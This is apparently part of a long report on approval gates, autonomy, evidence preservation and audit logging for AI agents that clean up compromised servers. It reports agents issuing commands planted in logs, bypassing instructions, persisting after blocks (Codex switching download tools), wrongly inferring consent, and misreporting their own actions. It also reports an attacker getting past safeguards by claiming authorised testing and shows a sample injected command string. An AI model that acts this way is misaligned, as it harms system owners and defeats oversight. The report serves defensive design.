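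With an approval gate, the harness holds a command back until the person answers. An instruction in the prompt, such as "ask me before you delete anything", can't do this. The model will usually follow it, but if the model issues a delete command anyway, the command runs. The six agencies warn that agents may bypass even system-level instructions to reach a goal, and in LogJack, Llama often issued planted commands after being told only to report.

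An attacker with enough access to a compromised host can alter a harness running on it, including its approval check, so it's safer to control the agent's permissions from somewhere else. The agencies recommend having a system issue credentials only when a high-impact action needs them. An agent with no credential for deleting a disk at the hosting company can't delete it, even if a log contains instructions to do so. This protection fails if a spare credential is stored in a file the agent can read, as one was at PocketOS.

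### What a request should show

Suppose the CentOS server from SecRespond were running, and an agent proposed stopping the miner's background service. Many approval prompts would show only the command and ask for a yes or no. The owner could judge the action much better from a fuller request. The evidence in this example request is invented.

| Part of the request | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact command | `systemctl disable --now system-update-helper` |
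| Target | One background service on the server web-1 |
| Evidence | No installed package owns the service, and the program it starts is connected to a known mining pool |
| Expected effect | The service stops now and doesn't start at the next boot, and processor use falls within a minute |
| Way back | `systemctl enable --now system-update-helper`, since the command deletes no program |
| Still unfixed | A scheduled job and root's start-up file can restart the miner, the root password is weak, and the database password may be stolen |

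The owner can check afterwards whether the expected effect occurred. If processor use doesn't fall, either the diagnosis or the repair was wrong. The last row is probably the most valuable, because incomplete plans were the agents' main weakness in SecRespond.

The harness should copy the command into the approval request from the text that will run. The agent has to write most of the rest, and its explanation can be persuasive even when it is wrong, as Pasquini and colleagues found. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that the second model, which reviews commands in auto mode, sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because these might lead it to a bad decision. A human reviewer needs the explanation, but the request can show which command produced each piece of evidence.

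Even the exact command may not tell the owner much about what will run. `bash fix.sh` runs whatever the script contains, so the owner needs to see the script too. On a compromised host, an attacker may also be able to edit the script after the owner approves it but before it runs, so the harness should run the same copy it showed the owner.

### A harmless fix that hides the malware

Requiring approval doesn't help much when the approver can't tell a good repair from a bad one. The developer in the Codex case accepted advice to slow the processor and considered the problem solved. If Codex had asked permission to do it directly, the developer would almost certainly have agreed. That would even have been reasonable, since slowing a processor does little damage and is easy to undo. The mistake was not finding out why the fans were loud, and an approval step, which can only block actions, would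 not have corrected it.

A second model wouldn't necessarily do better. Auto mode's reviewer checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and slowing the processor is none of these.

The "still unfixed" line might have helped, because a person with no security training can understand and act on "I have not checked which program is using the processor". But an agent that hasn't considered malware may write "nothing" on that line.

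Asking the owner to approve a plan before the agent runs any commands may help more, because a missing step is easier to notice in a plan than in a series of prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests. This suggests that they read plans more critically, but it doesn't show that they would notice a missing password change, because they may reject plans when they want a different feature or design.

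Some owners can ask someone else, such as a colleague who runs servers, to approve the plan. An owner with nobody to ask can at least limit the agent to changes that are easy to undo, but the owner's own approval does not show that the machine is clean.

### Approval out of habit

An earlier Anthropic article reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, they accepted 97%. A high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also accept 97% of commands if 97% were safe.

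An experiment Anthropic reported alongside the second figure is better evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task in a test environment. They knew it was a study but not what it measured. Partway through, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if the tester approved it.

Testers refused only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's reviewing model blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught six that the model missed, so together they would have caught 89.6%.

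The testers had less reason to be careful than an owner has during an intrusion, because the commands couldn't break anything of theirs. Anthropic also used the study to justify making auto mode the default in its product. But the testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so real owners could catch three times as many and still miss most of them.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, looking for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a production database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

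The reviewing model makes mistakes too. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases where the agent had exceeded its instructions, the model let 17% through. It usually detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite a project's history. The earlier article says auto mode doesn't replace careful human review of changes to high-stakes infrastructure, and the August article still advises users to check such changes themselves.

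An intrusion probably makes actions harder for the reviewing model to assess. The model doesn't receive command output, which protects it from planted instructions but also hides the evidence that a file is malicious. When the agent deletes a file during a clean-up, the model has to assess the deletion from the command and the owner's messages.

If the harness requires approval for every command, the owner may face dozens of prompts for listing processes and reading logs before the first deletion. By then, habit may have made them much less attentive, so the harness should require approval only for the few actions where a mistake would do serious damage.

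### Four positions on autonomy

The most cautious position is that an agent should only advise. Huntress roughly follows this approach. Its analysts use AI tools in many parts of an investigation, but experienced analysts review the results and are responsible for every verdict.

Some research supports this. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) reviewed 185 sources on agents that help run networks and computer systems. They found fairly strong evidence for agents that gather information and diagnose faults, but much weaker evidence for agents that change settings or make repairs. They leave room for agents to act, but want stronger safeguards at each level of autonomy. They define each level by which tools can only read, which can make changes, and which gates the agent cannot bypass. They also separate permission to draft a change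 from permission to apply it.

Advice is not automatically safe, though. Codex only advised the developer about the fans.

Another position is that a person should approve every change. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised individuals to keep a human reviewing, approving and monitoring an agent's actions, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The joint guidance from May requires approval only for high-impact actions, but it also limits organisations to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this limit rules out using an agent to clean a compromised server. That is reasonable advice for a ministry with an incident-response team, but it is less convincing for a developer whose alternative is to search for commands online.

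Others want agents to take some limited actions alone. Shaun Khalfan, head of security at PayPal, described this approach at the RSAC conference in March. Witts (2026) reports in *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try* that PayPal removes the human in some cases where it is certain that a pattern of activity is harmful. In July, after OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) called agents a potential "force multiplier" for defenders. It wanted higher-risk activities to require approval, and it wanted a way to reverse agents' actions and to halt them.

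The certainty Khalfan describes is about the threat, but an agent can identify a threat correctly and still contain uncompromised systems, as often happened in OpenSec. Pre-authorised actions therefore need limits on what they may affect, however reliable the detection is.

The last position is that people are too slow to be involved. Francis deSousa, chief operating officer of Google Cloud, told the same conference that a human in the loop is too slow for many defensive processes when the attacker is an AI agent. Kevin Mandia, founder of the security company Armadin, went further and told the Wall Street Journal, "You can't have a human in the loop" (quoted in Berrey, 2025, *Speed Is a Trap*). Berrey accepts that no person can sort a thousand alerts in an instant, but thinks full autonomy would lead to a corporate catastrophe.

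Both men lead companies that sell security products, and neither said, in the remarks quoted, that an agent should be free to run any command on any machine. Emma Smith, head of security at the telecoms company Vodafone, takes a milder view. She told the conference that people should oversee the process instead of checking each step, partly because checking hundreds of actions is dull.

Fear of disruption has kept many companies from automating security decisions. CRN's *Automating More Security Decisions Key To Keeping Up With AI Attacks* quotes Paul Nguyen, co-founder of the security company Permiso, on the worry about being fired for an action that takes down the chief executive's email.

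### How fast attackers move

The usual measure of an attacker's speed is breakout time, the time between their first access and their move to another system. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that breakout time averaged 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025, with a fastest case of 27 seconds. According to SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026), one attacker began sending data out within four minutes of getting in.

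Witts reports deSousa saying that breakout times have fallen from more than ten minutes to under 30 seconds. That fits CrowdStrike's fastest case, but its average is 29 minutes, more than 60 times as long. Many attacks would leave time to get approval from an owner who answers within two minutes, but not from one who is asleep. Detecting the attack also takes up some of the 29 minutes.

Removing human approval wouldn't make the response fast enough to stop the fastest attacks. In a test reported in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026), a model took between 19 and 58 seconds after an alert to propose an action, excluding any time for approval. An attacker who moves on in 27 seconds would often be gone before the model proposed anything. Fixed rules, which need no language model, are a better defence when seconds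 matter.

In the July 2026 attack by an AI agent that SANS examines, a 15-minute wait for approval would have mattered far less than the missed alerts. Four days passed between the first probing and the full attack, and alerts fired over a weekend at too low a severity to reach anyone on call. However, SANS estimates that AI attackers gain higher privileges and move between machines about 47 times as fast as human benchmarks.

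### When a gate is worth the wait

A gate prevents some errors but gives the attacker more time. It is worth having when

share of errors caught × error rate × cost of an error > delay × harm per minute.

If one in ten of an agent's proposed actions is wrong, a wrong action costs $2,000 on average, and a careful reviewer catches 80% of the errors, then requiring approval saves an average of 0.8 × 0.1 × $2,000 = $160 per action. All the numbers here are invented except the share of errors caught in the third row, which comes from Anthropic's experiment.

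| Reviewer | Wait | Harm per minute | Errors avoided | Cost of waiting | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% | 15 minutes | $5 | $160 | $75 | Yes |
| Catches 80% | 15 minutes | $500 | $160 | $7,500 | No |
| Catches 13.6% | 15 minutes | $5 | $27 | $75 | No |
| Catches 80% | 1 minute | $100 | $160 | $100 | Yes |
| Catches 80% | 8 hours | $5 | $160 | $2,400 | No |

With the careful reviewer and a 15-minute wait, the approval gate stops being worthwhile once waiting causes about $10.70 of harm per minute. An inattentive reviewer can make a gate worse than no gate, because the delay gives the attacker more time and the review adds little protection. The error rate matters as much as the reviewer. At OpenSec's error rate of about three in ten, the savings would triple to $480.

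The formula leaves out the reviewer's time and the good actions the reviewer wrongly refuses. It also assumes that harm accumulates at a constant rate, which fits a cryptominer better than credential theft. Once an attacker has stolen the credentials, another ten minutes of delay may add little harm.

The calculation should count only the harm that the proposed action would stop. Deleting a miner's file prevents almost no harm per minute if the miner has stopped and nothing can restart it, so the deletion can wait for approval even if the owner is asleep. Cutting a host off the network while an attacker is copying customer records prevents a lot of harm per minute.

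This is a reason to treat the two differently. If disconnecting the host immediately reduces the harm from $500 a minute to $5, the owner has time to review every later step, and the case moves from the second row of the table to the first. The main exception is malware that destroys files when it loses its connection, so the owner may prefer to pre-authorise freezing the whole machine.

For a single rented server, the following division seems sensible:

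| Action | Approval | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Listing processes, reading logs and settings | None, within agreed folders | Frequent prompts would wear out the owner's attention |
| Disconnecting or freezing the server | In advance, within limits | Waiting may be costly, and the owner can reverse it |
| Stopping an unfamiliar process | Each time, unless the owner has listed what must keep running | It may be a billing job |
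| Deleting files, restarting the server | Each time | The owner may lose data or evidence for good |
| Revoking keys | Each time, but urgently | Services may fail, and some malware reacts |
| Sending files off the server | Each time | A planted instruction could use this to steal data |

The joint guidance supports several of these choices. It gives system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records as examples of actions that need a human checkpoint. Under the guidance, the system should also hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. On a compromised host, such a request is suspicious in itself because attackers often want logs deleted.

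### Approving an action in advance

A pre-authorised action still needs a person's approval, but the person gives it before the emergency and has time to think. "The agent may contain threats" is too vague to be useful. A better version would be:

"If the hosting provider's traffic records show web-1 contacting a known mining pool, the agent may disconnect web-1 from everything except my address. It must notify me at once, and only I may reconnect the server. It may not touch db-1. This permission ends after 30 days unless I renew it."

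The condition relies on the provider's records because an attacker could write false evidence into the server's own logs. But an attacker who controls web-1 could still contact a mining pool to make the agent take the website down. The owner should pre-authorise the action only if they could tolerate an attacker choosing when it happens.

Reconnecting this server automatically after an hour would limit how long a false alarm keeps it disconnected, but it would also let a real attacker back in, so the owner decides when to reconnect it. A busy shop with frequent false alarms might choose automatic reconnection instead.

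The written permission needs enforcement as much as any other gate. A small program on another machine could hold a credential that can change only web-1's firewall. The agent could ask this program to disconnect the server but couldn't read the credential. The program should check the conditions at every request, since the joint guidance warns that a system that checks permissions only at start-up may act on an approval that no longer applies.

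### Why program names are a poor guide

Coding agents often let users approve a program by name, after which it runs without further approval. This works for a few narrow tools but not for most of the programs that matter.

Suppose an owner gets tired of approving Python tests and allows every command that starts with `python`. The agent can now delete a whole folder without approval by running `python -c "import shutil; shutil.rmtree('/srv/data')"`. Python can also start any other program, so the owner has effectively approved everything the agent's account can do.

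Anthropic found in June 2026 that 5% of active command-line users had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had rules allowing programs such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent. Some of these users may have written the rules for a low-risk machine, but the rules would still apply if they later used the same agent in manual mode to investigate an intrusion. Auto mode ignores such rules, but Anthropic admits that its list of rules to ignore will always be incomplete.

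The name of an ordinary tool also doesn't show whether a command is safe. `systemctl status` shows what a service is doing, while `systemctl stop` shuts it down. `curl` can check whether a website is up or upload a file of passwords. A line that starts with a harmless command can also run a dangerous one after it.

Auto mode's reviewing model is therefore instructed to judge what a command would do. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the model is supposed to judge the script's contents. This handles cases that no list of names could cover, but the model's judgement is sometimes wrong.

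### Choosing from a fixed list of actions

Koutidis and colleagues avoid the problem by not letting the model write commands. Their system is for companies that collect security events from many machines on a central server, which they call the manager. It works in the following order:

1. A small program on each machine sends events to the manager, which groups related ones into an incident.
2. A filter checks the incident's text for planted instructions. If it finds any, the main model never receives the text.
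3. The model analyses the incident and picks from six actions: block a network address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a script that the manager supplies. It also names the target, such as the address to block.
4. The manager confirms that the action is on the list and that the target has the right format.
5. The manager builds the command from a template for that machine's operating system. It then checks that the command uses a permitted program and contains no special characters that could start a second command.
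6. If the operator has chosen manual approval, the command waits for a person. The program on the machine then runs it, and the manager records the command, the model's reasoning and the result.

The model chooses the action and its target, but not the wording of the command. Suppose a planted log entry causes the model to give the address as `198.51.100.7; rm -rf /srv`. In an ordinary shell, the part after the semicolon would delete the `/srv` folder. The manager rejects the whole target because it isn't a valid network address.

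Koutidis and colleagues tested the filter separately from the list of actions, using 200 hostile texts disguised as log entries and 1,000 ordinary log lines. Without the filter, the model recognised 25.0% of the hostile texts. With it, the system caught 94.5% and wrongly blocked one ordinary line. The median time per request rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds because ordinary text now needed three model calls instead of one. That delay is tolerable when a person has to approve the action anyway, but the researchers advise against using the system where a response has to be immediate.

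The 94.5% figure probably overstates the protection against a skilled attacker. The hostile texts came from published collections of jailbreak prompts, which mostly ask a model for something it should refuse. A false but plausible repair, like those in Pasquini and colleagues' attacks, contains no such request and may be much harder to recognise.

The researchers also ran three simulated attacks against a working system. From 54 alerts, the model proposed 41 actions, and all 41 waited for approval, so none ran:

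- In the password-guessing attack, it correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address 36 times. A person who had to approve each proposal separately would have seen 36 nearly identical requests, which is a good way to create the habit of clicking yes.
- In an attack that opened a remote shell, it correctly chose to kill a process but took the target from the wrong field. The target didn't have the format of a process number, so the manager would have rejected it.
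- In an attack with a stolen account, it never proposed disabling the account. It proposed blocking the attacker's address four times instead.

Koutidis and colleagues say that the system contained both kinds of mistake. That is fair for the wrong process, but it overstates how well the system contained the mistake with the stolen account. Blocking an address is on the list, so the command could have run if somebody had approved it, and the attacker could then have logged in again from another address.

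The format check is similarly limited because it can confirm that a target is a network address but not whether the address belongs to an attacker or to the company's payment provider. Two of the six actions, killing a process and deleting a file, can also do permanent damage. Listing an action makes it predictable, but an operator still has to decide which listed actions need approval every time.

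The list is also too short for a full repair. It has no action for installing an update or restoring an earlier setting, and the researchers say that such work needs either a longer list or a human approval step. Deleting a malicious scheduled job may require removing one line from a file that also schedules the nightly backup, but the built-in actions can only quarantine or delete the whole file. An operator could write a script to remove one line, but each addition like this gives the model more ways to do harm.

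Their design still suits containment well, because a few simple actions cover most of what an agent needs to do quickly. A developer with one server could copy it with two or three short scripts, such as one that disconnects the server and one that moves a named file to quarantine, and let the agent run only those without approval.

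## Preserving evidence and recording what the agent did

On most Linux file systems, moving a suspicious file to quarantine resets its change time, which may be the best evidence of when the attacker put it there. A script that does this can therefore destroy evidence, even though it seems harmless enough to run without approval. Little is lost if the agent records the old change time before moving the file.

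The owner of a compromised host needs both the evidence of the intrusion and a log of the response. The evidence is everything the attacker left behind, such as programs, log entries and open connections. It is already there when the agent starts work, and any change to the machine can destroy part of it. Somebody has to create the log of the response by recording what the owner and the agent do.

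The attacker's activity and the owner's are easy to confuse because the same file can record both. A shell history, for example, may mix their commands. An investigator also needs a log of the agent's actions to interpret the evidence. Suppose the last-access times in a folder of customer invoices are all 14:03. Either the attacker read the invoices then, or the agent was searching the disk for malware. If the log shows such a search at 14:03, the investigator knows to disregard those times.

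### The shortest-lived evidence first

Brezinski and Killalea (2002), in *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, advise responders to collect the data that will disappear soonest before anything else. The guidelines, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as RFC 3227, give this order of volatility for a typical system:

1. the processor's registers and cache
2. the process list, the memory, and the kernel's tables of network routes and neighbouring machines
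3. temporary file systems
4. the disk
5. logs and monitoring data on other machines
6. the physical configuration and the layout of the network
7. archival media, such as backup tapes.

Running any command changes the first item, so an owner with a shell can do little to preserve it and in practice starts with the second. The fifth may deserve a higher place today, because a hosting provider may delete its traffic records after a few days, and they are often the only evidence that the attacker couldn't edit.

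Brezinski and Killalea also tell responders to collect first and analyse later. A coding agent tends to do the opposite, because it reads the output of each command before choosing the next. If its first command shows a miner, it may well propose killing the miner before it has saved anything. They also recommend automating collection and minimising the decisions made during it, so a short fixed script is more suitable than an agent's judgement. The script could save the process list (including each process's parent), the network connections and the logged-in users, and send them to another machine. It would take seconds, and the agent could then analyse the saved copy.

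Disconnecting the host can destroy evidence, which complicates the order of collection. The guidelines recommend cutting off outside access before collecting, but even in 2002 they warned that some malware wipes evidence when it loses its connection. The host's open connections also start to disappear once it is off the network. It seems best to save the list of connections first, then isolate the host in a way that suits the suspected malware, and then collect the rest.

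Full copies of memory and disk take much longer. At 100 megabits per second, uploading 16 GB of memory takes about 21 minutes, and a 200 GB disk takes about four and a half hours. A provider's snapshot avoids the need to upload the disk. If the malware is an ordinary cryptocurrency miner, the owner could reasonably save only the suspicious process's memory.

### What a clean-up destroys

| Action | What may be lost | Questions that may then have no answer |
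|---|---|---|
| Killing a process | Its memory, its connections and the link to its parent process | What started it? Which servers did it contact? |
| Deleting its file | The program, its timestamps and the account that owned it | When did it arrive, and through which account? What could it steal? |
| Removing a scheduled job | The job's command and date | Where did it download malware from? Do other machines contact the same address? |
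| Rebooting | All memory, and any temporary files kept there | Was there malware that never touched the disk? |
| Reinstalling over the old disk | Everything else on the host, including its logs | What did the attacker copy, and whose data was it? |

A small detail such as the miner's parent process can help explain the attack. If the web server started the miner, the attacker probably came in through the website. If the scheduler started it, the owner has found a persistence mechanism but not yet the entry point. This information takes up one line of the process list and is lost when the process ends, unless somebody saved it.

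Linux also keeps a running program's file available even after the program deletes it. If the miner is process 2231, `cp /proc/2231/exe /mnt/evidence/miner` will usually recover the file, but only until the process ends. Wake jokes that about 75% of incident-response work is answering two questions: how a program got onto the machine and what it does. Killing the process and deleting the file before copying anything can leave both unanswered.

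The last row of the table matters most to people other than the server's owner. If the server held customers' records, the owner has to decide whom to warn, and may be legally required to warn them. Access logs might show that the attacker downloaded only one folder, containing the records of 40 customers. Without those logs, the owner has to either warn every customer or guess which ones were affected.

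Evidence can also reveal victims the owner has never heard of. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes an attacker who used a stranger's server as a base for further attacks. The server's owner downloaded the attacker's working directory before cleaning the machine. The directory contained more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and Codex, along with evidence of breaches at 14 or more companies. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), the attacker had also asked Claude to edit a résumé with his full name on it.

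An agent asked to "delete everything the attacker left" would have destroyed all this evidence while completing its task correctly. However, the logs didn't show whether the attacker ever made money from the stolen data.

### Why an agent's commands look like an attacker's

A clean-up can remove evidence, but the agent also adds traces of its own. The analysts who had to separate Codex's commands from the attackers' at Huntress' client faced a common problem. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examined a week of alerts from Windows machines in June 2026. Of the hits on rules that blocked coding agents or programs they had started, counted by machine, 56.2% were for credential access and 28.8% were for suspicious execution.

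The percentages describe alerts, so they don't show how much of their time agents spend on passwords. One common trigger was an add-on that lets Claude Code control a web browser and decrypts the browser's stored data to do so. Sophos considers this almost certainly benign but thinks the alert was justified.

In another case, Codex tried to download the Python installer from Python's official site with certutil, a Windows certificate tool that attackers often misuse for downloads. Sophos' software blocked it. Codex tried other versions of the command, then switched to a second tool that attackers also favour, and the software blocked that too. Sophos notes that switching methods after a failure was once a way to tell a live attacker from a simple script.

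Other similarities between agents' and attackers' commands probably come from how agents work. Each command requires another exchange with the model, so an agent saves time by chaining several operations into one line. Error messages use up the limited text that the model can process, so the agent discards them. To check whether a website works, the agent sends requests to local services. Attackers produce similar commands because they want to finish quickly, avoid detection and find out what is running.

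Elastic, another security company, describes a case that its analysts couldn't settle. On 23 July 2026, a developer's Mac raised alerts about shells running under Claude Code, in sessions that included a flag for skipping permission prompts. The shells did the following:

- They requested a login page at a temporary public address until it responded, discarding the pages they received. They then sent a username and password and downloaded figures on spending.
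- They opened a tunnel that made a program on the Mac reachable from the internet without any change to the firewall.
- They installed macOS startup items to keep the tunnel running, including one that ran every 60 seconds.
- They searched for related processes.

The tunnel could have been set up by an intruder who wanted lasting access, or by a developer who wanted to see a private dashboard from elsewhere. The tunnel services are free and popular with both groups. Elastic recommends recording both explanations when the evidence supports both, which is more useful to the next investigator than a single verdict.

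Elastic's shorter cases are more worrying. In one, a Cursor session tried to extract decrypted passwords and tokens from a Mac's keychain, the system's password store, and Elastic's software blocked it. In another, Claude Code downloaded an unsigned program over an unencrypted connection and tried to remove the mark that makes macOS check downloaded files. But Claude Code's documented behaviour includes reading its own login token from the keychain, so even a keychain alert isn't conclusive.

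### An agent as the parent process

Elastic advises against automatically closing alerts just because a known coding agent started the command, and the OALABS case is a strong reason to agree. The attacker's copy of Claude had belonged to a software developer, who had used it for months to design websites. Someone broke into the developer's server on 2 February 2026 and copied the whole server elsewhere two weeks later. The session logs show the developer and the attacker using the same installation.

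The attacker's working directory also held other stolen copies of Claude, so this was probably routine. Cisco's security research group, Talos, has separately collected many prompt logs from malicious users of Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini.

The agents' own safeguards don't separate the two groups reliably either. In those 1,000 sessions, Claude reported nine policy violations and Codex one. The attacker usually got past the safeguards by claiming to be doing authorised security testing. The models were at least a generation old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

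A detection rule from Elastic (2026) rates any alert from its endpoint software as critical if a coding agent or its direct child process caused it. This makes sense during normal operation, when such an alert may mean that a prompt injection has worked. It would help less during an agent-led clean-up, because the agent's false alarms would get the same critical rating as a real attack that came through an agent.

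A better method is to compare two independent records. In *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic*, Niemi describes how Elastic's security team matches the agent's log with EDR records by time and host. The agent's log contains the user's request and the command the agent chose. The EDR records show which processes started, files changed and connections opened. If the EDR records show a command, but the agent's log contains neither that command nor the one that started it, the owner should treat the command as the attacker's until somebody explains it.

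A command that matches a request may still not be legitimate, because the attacker may have typed the request. The user has to read the requests and confirm that they made them. *Lab Notes* (2026), a study of Claude Code's session files as evidence, points out that users often grant broad permission at the start and may never learn what the agent then did in their name.

### One entry in a usable log

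Suppose the owner of the CentOS server approves the agent's request to stop the miner's background service. The log entry might look like this, with invented details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 41, on 2 October 2026 at 14:07:31 UTC (the server's clock is 42 seconds slow) |
| Requester | The owner, in message 12: "Stop the miner" |
| Model and version | Example Model 4.2, in harness version 1.9.3 |
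| Evidence read | Entry 33, the provider's record of traffic to a mining pool, and entry 36, which links the service to process 2231 |
| Evidence saved | Entries 38 to 40: the connections, the program file and the process's memory, each with a checksum |
| Exact command | `systemctl disable --now system-update-helper` |
| Approval | The owner accepted this command once, at 14:07:24 |
| Output | One line reporting that the system removed the service's start-up link |
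| Exit status | 0, meaning success |
| State before | Service running, process 2231 using 97% of the processor |
| State ten seconds after | Service stopped, processor at 4% |
| State five minutes after (entry 42) | Processor at 96%, new process 2675 started by the scheduler |

The exit status shows only that `systemctl` did what the agent asked. If the log ended there, or even ten seconds later, it would record a successful repair. The reading after five minutes shows that the scheduled job has restarted the miner. This reading belongs in a separate entry because nobody should be able to edit earlier entries.

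The checksums let an investigator confirm that the saved files haven't changed. The 42-second clock difference can reverse the apparent order of two events when someone compares the server's logs with the provider's. The approval field should record who or what approved the command. The events Niemi describes distinguish a user's single acceptance from an "always allow" choice, an automatic rule and a refusal.

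Many existing logs lack some of these fields. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed past agent sessions through a program that checked them against safety rules. Those sessions' logs rarely recorded approvals and never recorded times, and the program wrongly flagged 29.3% of the harmless sessions.

A full list of commands leaves out part of what happened. Shah and Kathrotia ran 240 simulated sessions, half of them with a planted fault, such as a hidden instruction in something the agent read or a user's rule that disappeared when the harness condensed the conversation. A log of tool calls alone revealed 20 of the 120 faults. A fuller log, which also recorded the text the model received, what the harness dropped and what the agent saved to memory, revealed 118. Neither log produced any false positives.

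The researchers chose faults that their own records could reveal, so real incidents would probably give less impressive results. But lost instructions are a real problem. In another experiment they cite, methods for condensing conversations kept only 17% of the user's constraints on average. If an agent deletes a file despite an order to copy everything first, the investigator needs to know whether the order was still in the text the model received. The log should therefore record the instructions in force at each step.

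### Where to keep the log

*Lab Notes* reports that Claude Code's local transcript includes each command's time, exact wording, full output and working directory, which covers much of the table. But both the attacker and the agent may be able to edit the transcript. At Huntress' client, the attackers deleted more than 40 log files. An agent can also delete its own log, by mistake or because a planted instruction tells it to.

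Running the agent on a clean machine largely solves this, because the harness then writes the log there. If the agent has to run on the compromised host, the harness should send each log entry off the host immediately. It should send the command before running it, so that a record survives if the command crashes the server, and send the result afterwards.

Anthropic's *Monitoring* explains how to export Claude Code's events through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for sending such data to another system. The owner has to switch the export on. Niemi adds that it hides prompts and command arguments unless the owner enables two further settings, so an owner who only switches on the export may have a log without the exact commands. Niemi's list of events includes whether a tool call succeeded and how long it took, but not its output, so it's worth copying the local transcript off the host as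 well.

The account that sends the entries should be able to add new ones but not change or delete old ones. An attacker who steals its credential could still send false entries, or so many that the real ones are hard to find.

Shah and Kathrotia also recommend linking the entries in a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and any change to the data almost certainly changes it. Each entry includes the fingerprint of the one before:

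hash of entry 41 = SHA-256(hash of entry 40 + contents of entry 41)

In a hash-chained log, each entry stores the hash of the one before it, so if someone later alters entry 20, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 21. But an attacker who controls the whole file can recalculate every later hash or delete the last entries. The chain therefore protects the log only if another system holds at least the latest hash and the attacker can't modify the agent's harness.

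Brezinski and Killalea also advise against writing a transcript to media that are part of the evidence. This is sensible on a compromised host, because deleted files often remain on disk until new data overwrites them, and a long transcript could overwrite some of them.

### Secrets and cost

An agent that searches a server for stolen keys will print some of them, and its transcript will record them. *Blacklight* (Kramer, 2026) presents a tool that helps security testers find coding agents' files on a machine and decide which to copy. Kramer ranks session transcripts as the most useful files after login credentials, because they can contain passwords, internal addresses and a description of what the user was working on. An attacker who missed a password file could therefore find its contents in the transcript of the clean-up.

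Sending the log off the host protects it from the attacker there but also copies the secrets in it to a second location. Anthropic warns administrators of Cowork, its desktop agent, that exported events include users' prompts, file paths and web addresses, which they may need to filter.

Removing everything sensitive would make the log useless, since an investigator needs the exact commands. Shah and Kathrotia suggest replacing fixed identifiers with keyed hashes, which are fingerprints that nobody can reproduce without a secret key. The same method could let an investigator see that one password appeared in three files without revealing the password itself. An ordinary hash would be weaker, because someone could hash millions of likely passwords and look for a match. The unredacted log can go into encrypted storage that few people can open.

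The owner has to replace the stolen credentials anyway, and doing so also makes the copies in the log useless. Replacing them doesn't protect any customer data in the log, so the agent should avoid printing that data.

The log takes little storage or time to write. In Shah and Kathrotia's test, an entry averaged 524 bytes, so a thousand entries take up about half a megabyte. Writing most types of entry took around 20 microseconds or less. These figures exclude the full text of outputs, which can be much larger, and any check that needs another call to a model. For most owners, the memory and disk copies will take far more storage and time than the log.

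### The agent's own account

An agent usually ends a clean-up by writing a summary, which may be the only record a busy owner keeps. Shah and Kathrotia warn that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, so they have the harness write each record instead. If the agent writes "I confirmed that the service had stopped", that shows only that the model produced the sentence, whereas the output of the command that checked the service is evidence about the service, as long as the host wasn't falsifying it.

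It can also be hard to work out afterwards where an agent went wrong. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test on logs of tasks that groups of agents had failed, in which the best of three automated methods identified the step responsible in only 14.2% of cases. The methods were early and the logs were complicated, but an agent's explanation of its own mistake deserves similar caution.

Summaries are still useful for finding things in a long log. OALABS had so many sessions to examine that it used Claude to build a tool for sorting them, which helped the researchers work out when the developer's sessions ended and the attacker's began. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, notes that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions from the July 2026 intrusion, and few people would read that many line by line. The agent should give the log entry number for every claim in its summary so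 that the owner can check the important ones.

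## What rollback can and cannot undo

A good log can show the owner which of the agent's commands broke the website, but it doesn't contain the files that command overwrote. Repairing the damage also requires a saved copy of the earlier state or a way to rebuild it.

Rollback means returning a system to an earlier recorded state. People also use the word loosely for reversing a single command, restoring data from a backup, or rebuilding the system from clean sources, but these have different effects. Suppose a cryptominer has been on an online shop's server since March. At 14:00 an agent cleaning the server damages the shop's email settings. A customer places an order at 14:10, and at 14:30 the owner notices that no confirmation went out.

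| What the owner does at 14:30 | The email settings | The 14:10 order | The miner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses the agent's command | Repaired | Kept | Still there |
| Rolls the server back to a snapshot from 13:59 | Repaired | Lost | Still there, along with anything the agent had removed since 13:59 |
| Restores last night's database backup | Still damaged | Lost | Still there |
| Builds a new server and imports the current data | Repaired, if the owner has a correct copy | Kept | Gone, unless it is in the imported data |

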